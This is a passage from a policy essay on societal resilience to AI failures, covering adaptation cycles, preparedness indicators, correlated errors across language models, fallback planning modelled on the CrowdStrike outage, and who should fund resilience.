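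Developers should also avoid making a problem sound small. In an example from Kasperson and colleagues, a regulator says that a contaminant in drinking water is a very low risk compared with others, and listeners conclude that the regulator does not care about the people the contaminant will harm. Microsoft's "literally a handful of examples" and OpenAI's "only" 0.1% risked the same reaction. Both companies could have published the numbers without "literally" and "only", and then said what they would do for the people included in them.

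A well-worded announcement can't make up for a fix that doesn't work. When X announced limits on Grok, reporters tested the claim with a few prompts. A developer should run the same kind of test before it announces a fix, and publish the result with the number of attempts. It is awkward to publish "We tried 2,000 requests of this kind and 3 still got through," but the statement will still be true if a journalist finds a fourth.

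## Preparing institutions and reducing dependence

A notice that tells parents to ask a pharmacist works only if the pharmacy is open and someone there can check a dose without the chatbot. Banks, hospitals and governments have to arrange such alternatives before an incident. Although they can do little about faults in the AI systems, they have a great deal of control over what happens when those systems fail.

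### The adaptation cycle

In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Jamie Bernardi, Gabriel Mukobi and their colleagues define adaptation as reducing the harm from AI while taking as given what AI systems can do and who has them. A bank that trains its staff to recognise AI-written fraud is adapting, whereas a developer that adds a safeguard to its model is changing what the model does. Like Toner, Bernardi and colleagues expect controls on models to work less well as training gets cheaper.

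They describe adaptation as a cycle of three steps:

1. Identify, forecast and assess the risks.
2. Identify possible responses and choose among them.
3. Carry out the chosen responses, measure how well they work, and start again with the risks that remain.

The possible responses differ in when they take effect. Avoidance makes a harmful use of AI harder or less attractive. Defence reduces the chance that the harmful use succeeds. Remedy limits the damage after it has succeeded.

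Suppose a bank learns that criminals are using a language model to write to its customers. The messages imitate the bank, mention real purchases from a shop's leaked records, and ask the customer to move their savings to a "safe account". Customers can no longer spot the fraud by looking for bad spelling. The bank first uses complaints, police reports and other banks' experience to estimate the losses at £3 million a month. It should also ask what criminals will try next, such as phone calls that imitate a relative's voice.

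The table shows how three kinds of response might reduce the loss. The percentages are invented.

| Response | Examples | Assumed effect | Monthly loss that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid | Stop criminals from opening accounts to receive the money; protect customers' contact details; prosecute | 30% fewer attempts | £2.1 million |
| Defend | Check the recipient's name; warn the customer; delay unusual payments for a few hours | Half of the remaining attempts fail | £1.05 million |
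| Remedy | Freeze the receiving account and return the money | The bank recovers 40% | £630,000 |

Together the measures remove 79% of the loss, although none removes more than half of the loss that reaches it. Since October 2024, British banks have had to refund most customers whom criminals trick into sending money, up to £85,000 per case, and the sending and receiving banks split the cost. A refund moves the loss to the banks without making it smaller, but it can save a customer from ruin and gives the banks a reason to pay for better defences.

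To measure a new warning, the bank could show it to a random half of the customers who make unusual payments. If 60 of 100,000 payments without the warning are fraudulent, compared with 36 of 100,000 with it, the warning seems to prevent 40% of the fraud, though the true figure could be between about 10% and 60%. The criminals may also move to a bank that has no warning. The first bank's figures would then improve while the country's losses stayed the same, so somebody has to measure the effect across all banks.

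Knowing what works is often not enough. Bernardi and colleagues point out that societies took decades to act against smoking after they understood the harm. People in government and business have to agree on the problem, and institutions need money and skilled staff. Some problems also require help from other countries, such as when a gang that targets a bank operates abroad.

### Measuring a country's preparedness

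A government needs to know where it is weak before it can choose what to improve. The Societal Capacity Assessment Framework by Gandhi and colleagues uses indicators to assess vulnerability, coping capacity and adaptive capacity. Indicators are facts to look up or ask an expert about. The prototype covers cyberattacks and chemical and biological attacks. The researchers tried it on Australia with public data, some of which appears below.

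| Component | Cyberattacks | Chemical and biological attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability | 97.1% of people use the internet; 30.5% of businesses with at least ten employees had suffered attacks, against an OECD average of 19.5% | 2.5 hospital beds per 1,000 people, against an OECD average of 4.6 |
| Coping capacity | A national response centre that works around the clock; 1.8 million software developers on GitHub | Two of six Queensland hospitals in a survey had trained for such attacks in the past year |
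| Adaptive capacity | 15% of government bodies met the required security practices in 2024 | Sellers of synthetic DNA have no duty to screen orders |

Some of these measures are weak stand-ins for what the researchers wanted to know. For example, most developers on GitHub are not security specialists. One entry is a B-minus that Anthropic's model Claude apparently gave Australia's health plan for chemical and biological incidents, judged against a NATO standard. Much of the health data came from an index published in 2021.

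The sources can also give very different impressions of the same country. The health index ranked Australia fifth in the world for healthcare capacity, though it has little more than half the average number of hospital beds. A United Nations agency put Australia in its top group for cybersecurity, while 85% of its government bodies fell short of the government's own rules. Gandhi and colleagues found no cybersecurity index that published its components in a useful form. Their framework includes how quickly people install security patches as an indicator, but the Australian results contain no figure for it. This is unfortunate because the attacks on Firefox in 2026 exploited the time between a fix and its installation.

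The researchers gave Australia no overall score. They had not defined adequate resilience and had no matching data from other countries, so they could not say whether a result was good or bad. A score would also have depended heavily on how they weighted the indicators. In the cyber data, 70% of businesses reported taking preventive measures and 15% of government bodies met their requirements. Weighting the two figures equally would give a score of 42.5%. The score would be 59% if the business figure had four fifths of the weight, and 26% if the government figure had four fifths.

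The researchers named four areas in which Australia could probably improve: medical stockpiles and supply chains, screening and training for chemical and biological attacks, government security practices, and the number of skilled cybersecurity staff. That list is more useful to a minister than a score of 42.5%. But the prototype leaves out emotional dependence and the loss of human skills, which the researchers propose adding in later versions, so a country could do well on every current indicator and still be unprepared for a chatbot that flatters millions of its citizens.

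### Measuring a company's contribution

Simons and colleagues apply the same framework to companies that supply AI agents, using 16 indicators to examine how a company's decisions make society more or less resilient. Four concern vulnerability, including how widely a company spreads its agents, how much authority it gives them, and whether it presents them as colleagues, which can make people trust them too much. Another four concern coping capacity and cover stopping an agent, recording what it does, sending risky decisions to a person, and repairing harm. The other eight concern adaptive capacity and include publishing incidents, rewarding outsiders who find faults, and giving customers tools to control their agents.

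The researchers tested the scheme on 21 public Microsoft documents. They searched for 306 terms, read the results and kept 142 relevant passages. The documents were most convincing on the kinds of resilience that Microsoft also sells. They described in detail how to give each agent an identity with limited permissions, how to test agents, and how to use AI to defend computer systems.

The documents were weaker on commitments that could cost Microsoft money or embarrass it. They contained no promise of an emergency shutdown and no firm limit beyond which the company would refuse to release a model. A model in the "critical" risk category would receive "further review and mitigations". Microsoft said that no "incident-level" event in 2024 had resulted from an AI malfunction, but did not make clear what counted as such an event. Meanwhile, it was encouraging customers to move from AI assistants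 to largely autonomous "digital workers".

Counting passages alone would have been misleading, because repairing harm was among the four indicators with the most passages, at 15, yet the researchers found no commitment to compensate anyone. The documents mostly used "remediation" to mean fixing security problems. The paper is inconsistent about stopping agents. Its text says the documents did not discuss rapid intervention, but its table lists software that detects and stops an agent's risky actions.

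Public documents cannot prove that a measure exists or works, and a company may have good measures that it does not describe. Simons and colleagues assume that undisclosed measures are less likely to exist. That is plausible for compensation, which a company would want to advertise, but less so for a shutdown procedure, which it might keep secret from attackers. They leave to future work whether other readers would classify the passages the same way, and whether companies that do well on the indicators have fewer or milder incidents. A regulator could quickly learn more about a company's ability to shut down an agent by asking it to stop one that is running and timing how long it takes.

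### Why many organisations fail together

Even a well-prepared organisation may find that its suppliers, competitors and backup all have the same fault. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a paper on insurance for AI agents, puts the combined market share of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google at 80%. A fault in one company's model can therefore reach hospitals, schools and banks at the same time. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) adds that models from different developers may have similar weaknesses because they have come to process information in similar ways.

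Researchers call the use of one algorithm by many decision-makers algorithmic monoculture, after the farming practice of planting a single crop, which one disease can destroy. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) shows that sharing an algorithm can make decisions worse even when nothing goes wrong. In its model, two firms each hire one person from the same applicants. The firms choose in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked applicant still available, using either its own recruiter's ranking or an algorithm's. The algorithm is more accurate than a recruiter, but it gives both firms the same ranking.

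Suppose one of three applicants is outstanding and the other two are equally ordinary. A recruiter ranks the outstanding applicant first 60% of the time, and the algorithm does so 70% of the time. When either gets it wrong, the outstanding applicant is equally likely to be ranked second or third. The table gives one firm's chance of hiring the outstanding applicant.

| | Other firm uses its recruiter | Other firm uses the algorithm |
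|---|---|---|
| Firm uses its recruiter | 44% | 40.5% |
| Firm uses the algorithm | 50.5% | 42.5% |

Each firm does better with the algorithm, whatever the other firm does, so both will choose it. The chance that either firm hires the outstanding applicant is then 85%. It would be 88% if both kept their recruiters, because a second recruiter often notices someone the first has missed. The best result, 91%, comes from one firm using the algorithm and the other using its recruiter. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that this kind of trap exists for any level of human accuracy, provided the rankings meet two fairly natural conditions.

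The loss in this example is small. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) derives a limit on the loss in a related model of a hiring market and concludes that monoculture does not seem to be a grave risk there. The danger is greater when an organisation relies on one system to catch another's mistakes.

Suppose one system backs up another, and each fails in 1% of cases. If their failures are independent, both fail in 100 of every million cases. But if the backup fails in half of the cases where the first system does, both fail in 5,000 of every million. The backup still halves the number of failures, but a manager who assumed independence would have expected it to remove 99% of them.

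#### How much the errors overlap

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected from random choice. On another set, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company had more similar errors, but so did more accurate models, even those from different companies. These percentages don't measure how often one model fails when another does, because they cover only questions both got wrong.

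The researchers also simulated 20 firms that each used a randomly chosen language model to pick a quarter of the same applicants for interview. About 20% of the applicants got no interviews, compared with the roughly 0.3% expected if the firms had chosen independently. All the firms were filling the same job, and some of those applicants were presumably unsuited to it, so not all of the difference is necessarily unfair.

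Later work has mostly found that models' errors overlap heavily. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote among 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5%. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, but the others often outvoted it. *Smart Alone, Blind Together* (2026) directly measured how often models failed together when tested on how well they understood a teammate in a game. Three copies of the same model were all wrong 3.5 to 18.6 times as often as they would have been if their errors were independent.

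Combining models can still help. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites an experiment in which a vote among three AI-written versions of a program cut the average number of failures from about 387 to 131. It also cites a study in which mixing models achieved less than half of the improvement expected if the models failed independently.

#### Similar models or hard questions?

In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) question how researchers should interpret such results, including those of Kim and colleagues, whose paper Garg also co-wrote. If two models each get half of the same questions wrong and their errors are independent, both will be wrong on about a quarter of the questions. But if half of the questions are so hard that any model fails and the rest are easy, both models will be wrong on the same half, even if they have nothing unusual in common.

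When Jo and colleagues allowed for the difficulty of each question, most of the apparent similarity between models disappeared, and some of it reversed. They then found that their correction could hide blind spots shared by all the models, because it counts a question as hard if most models get it wrong. OpenAI's models did not look especially alike when the researchers analysed them alone, but they did once models from other companies were included. The researchers could not tell from the data how much of the overlap came from the models and how much from the questions.

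A backup system doesn't help a bank with payments on which both it and the main system fail. The remedy depends on why they fail. If the two models share a weakness that other models lack, a sufficiently different model may help. If the case is hard for every model, the bank needs a person to review it or a rule that delays the payment.

### Preparing for a failure

The CrowdStrike outage shows that a brief fault can disrupt the people who depend on a system for days. On 19 July 2024 CrowdStrike, an American security company, sent a faulty update to Windows computers around the world. It withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but about 8.5 million computers had already crashed, and technicians had to repair many of them by hand. Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days. Gandhi and colleagues report severe disruption to Australian banks, airlines, police, media and telecommunications,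 and cite an early press estimate of more than A$1 billion in losses. This was not an AI failure, but a widely used AI model could stop working just as suddenly, as Claude Fable 5 did.

An organisation should begin by listing what it depends on, including the suppliers of its suppliers. *Cloud failure and cyber insurance* (2026) notes that engineers may have to trace a chain of connected services to find the cause of an outage. In October 2025, for example, a fault at Amazon's data centres in Virginia interrupted services at British banks. For AI, the list should name the model underlying each product, because two products from different companies may run on the same one. *Towards foundation models for insurance risk modelling* (2026) warns that switching between such products may leave the risk unchanged.

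The next step is to decide how long each service can be unavailable before the harm becomes unacceptable. The bank in the fraud example might use AI for three things:

| Service | Longest acceptable outage | Fallback |
|---|---|---|
| Checking suspicious payments | 15 minutes | An older rule-based filter, with staff checking the largest payments |
| Answering customers' questions | One day | More staff on the telephones |
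| Drafting internal reports | Two weeks | Staff write them |

The bank then has to check that each fallback can handle the work. Suppose the AI examines 20,000 suspicious payments a day. Fifty employees who spend five minutes on each payment can examine 4,800 in an eight-hour day, which would leave 15,200 payments waiting at the end of the first day. The bank could have staff check only the largest 4,800 payments and let the old filter decide on the rest. This would miss more small frauds but avoid holding up thousands of customers' payments, including rent.

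A second AI supplier could handle the full volume. *Meta-Benchmarks for Financial-Services LLM Evaluation* (2026) recommends naming a substitute from a different provider for each model, estimating how much worse it would perform, and completing the security and legal reviews before anyone needs it. The bank should choose this substitute by measuring its errors. In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026), a checker from a different model family made errors at least as similar to the original model's as other checkers did. The bank could test a candidate on 200 frauds that its main model missed. If the candidate also misses 100 of them, it will be useful when the main supplier is offline but much less useful for catching the main model's mistakes.

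A second supplier may be overwhelmed if many customers switch to it at once. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* says that most developers of AI applications keep backups with other providers, so an outage at one provider could send many of them to the others on the same day. On 4 June 2024, ChatGPT, Claude and the AI search engine Perplexity all had outages within hours of one another. TechCrunch suggested that people leaving ChatGPT might have overloaded the other two, though nobody confirmed this. An organisation that runs an essential service should therefore reserve capacity with its second supplier or keep a fallback that needs no AI.

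During the CrowdStrike outage, many English doctors' surgeries lost access to their appointment and records system. Staff could still use paper notes and write prescriptions by hand, so patients could get urgent medicines, although the work was slow.

An organisation should rehearse its fallback because fallback plans often rely on something that fails in the same incident. During the CrowdStrike outage, some technicians needed recovery keys to unlock crashed computers, but the keys were on servers that had also crashed. The bank could switch off its AI payment checks for an hour on a quiet morning, then for a whole busy day, and record how long the changeover takes and what goes wrong. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes that resilience improves with repeated attempts but that real disruptions offer few chances to practise. Rehearsals provide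 some of those chances and do much less harm.

#### Keeping people's skills

A manual fallback also depends on people who can still do the work. In 2025 researchers reported on four Polish centres where doctors had begun using AI to find growths during colonoscopies. When the doctors worked without the AI, they found at least one precancerous growth in 22.4% of examinations, down from 28.4% before they started using it. The study was observational, so a change in patients or workload could explain part of the decline, but it suggests that experienced people can lose skills within months.

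Aviation has dealt with dependence on automation for decades. In 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration urged airlines to let pilots fly by hand more often in suitable conditions, because constant use of the autopilot could weaken their skills. A bank could likewise have each fraud investigator work without AI one day in every ten, then check their decisions against later evidence of fraud. If their accuracy falls, the bank should schedule more days without AI. New employees need more of these days than experienced ones because they haven't yet developed the skill.

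#### What one organisation cannot see

*The AI Resilience Gap* (2026) argues that when a whole sector uses the same few models, individual firms can neither see nor correct the resulting dependence. A bank, for example, can list its own suppliers but not those of every other bank. If a shared model fails, all the banks could lose their fraud checks at the same time, even if each bank's choice of model was sensible.

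Financial regulators already have some powers over the technology suppliers that firms depend on. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act covers important technology suppliers to financial firms, and the UK can designate a supplier as a "critical third party", which gives regulators direct authority over some of its work. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (July 2026) predicted that the UK would designate major AI providers by the end of 2026. Hospitals and schools could benefit from similar oversight. At a minimum, a health ministry could collect hospitals' lists of the models they use and look for any model whose loss would affect most hospitals.

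### Who should pay

Simons and colleagues summarise an argument from the International AI Safety Report that organisations underinvest in resilience because the benefits are spread widely. Suppose a shared fraud-warning system costs £10 million and saves 20 banks £2.5 million each. The total saving is £50 million, but no bank would build the system alone, because it would lose £7.5 million. If all 20 share the cost, each pays £500,000 and gains £2 million. But each bank would gain more if the other 19 paid for the system, so the banks may need a regulator to make everyone contribute.

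Taxes usually pay for resilience that benefits the whole public, such as hospital stockpiles. Bernardi and colleagues call for governments, philanthropists and companies to fund adaptation to AI, which they compare with adaptation to climate change. The OECD estimates that climate adaptation receives 27% of climate finance. Voluntary contributions from AI companies have been small. The Societal Resilience Fund that Microsoft and OpenAI announced in May 2024 had $2 million, about 0.3% of the estimated Australian losses from the CrowdStrike outage two months later.

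Insurance can spread the cost of an isolated failure, but it is less suited to one that affects many customers at once. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) cites an insurance executive's view that insurers may be able to absorb a large loss from one customer but cannot easily price a failure at an AI provider that affects many. Insurers can handle hurricanes partly because they can measure a storm's strength and have long records of past damage. They have no comparable scale for a faulty model update. They can still help by charging less to customers who have a tested fallback.

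A more basic objection is that the public should not have to pay for protection from a company's product, and that talk of resilience shifts the developer's responsibility onto everyone else. For example, Simons and colleagues found that Microsoft's guidance tended to make customers responsible for using agents safely, when the company could have made the products safe by default. Public spending on resilience could also make the problem worse, because developers have less reason to prevent faults if somebody else will deal with the consequences.

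The objection holds for faults that the developer can fix more cheaply than others can guard against them. If a repair costs £1 million, and 10,000 organisations would each have to spend £2,000 to protect themselves, the repair saves £19 million. Some people, such as the women in Grok's pictures, cannot protect themselves at all. The developer should repair such faults and compensate people for harm caused by an unreasonable delay.

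But developers cannot prevent every surprise, and nobody can recall an open-weight model. Even a responsible developer could not rehearse a hospital's fallback plan, because it does not know the wards, staff or patients. The hospital has to do that work, but that does not mean it should pay for it. For example, a 1% levy on £10 billion of annual AI sales would raise £100 million a year for rehearsals, backup systems and training in places that could not otherwise afford them.

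A levy would charge careful and careless developers the same rate, and it would raise nothing from a foreign company that gives its model away. Developers might also claim that paying it met their obligations. Governments should therefore combine it with liability for preventable faults, so that a company still saves money by making its product safer.
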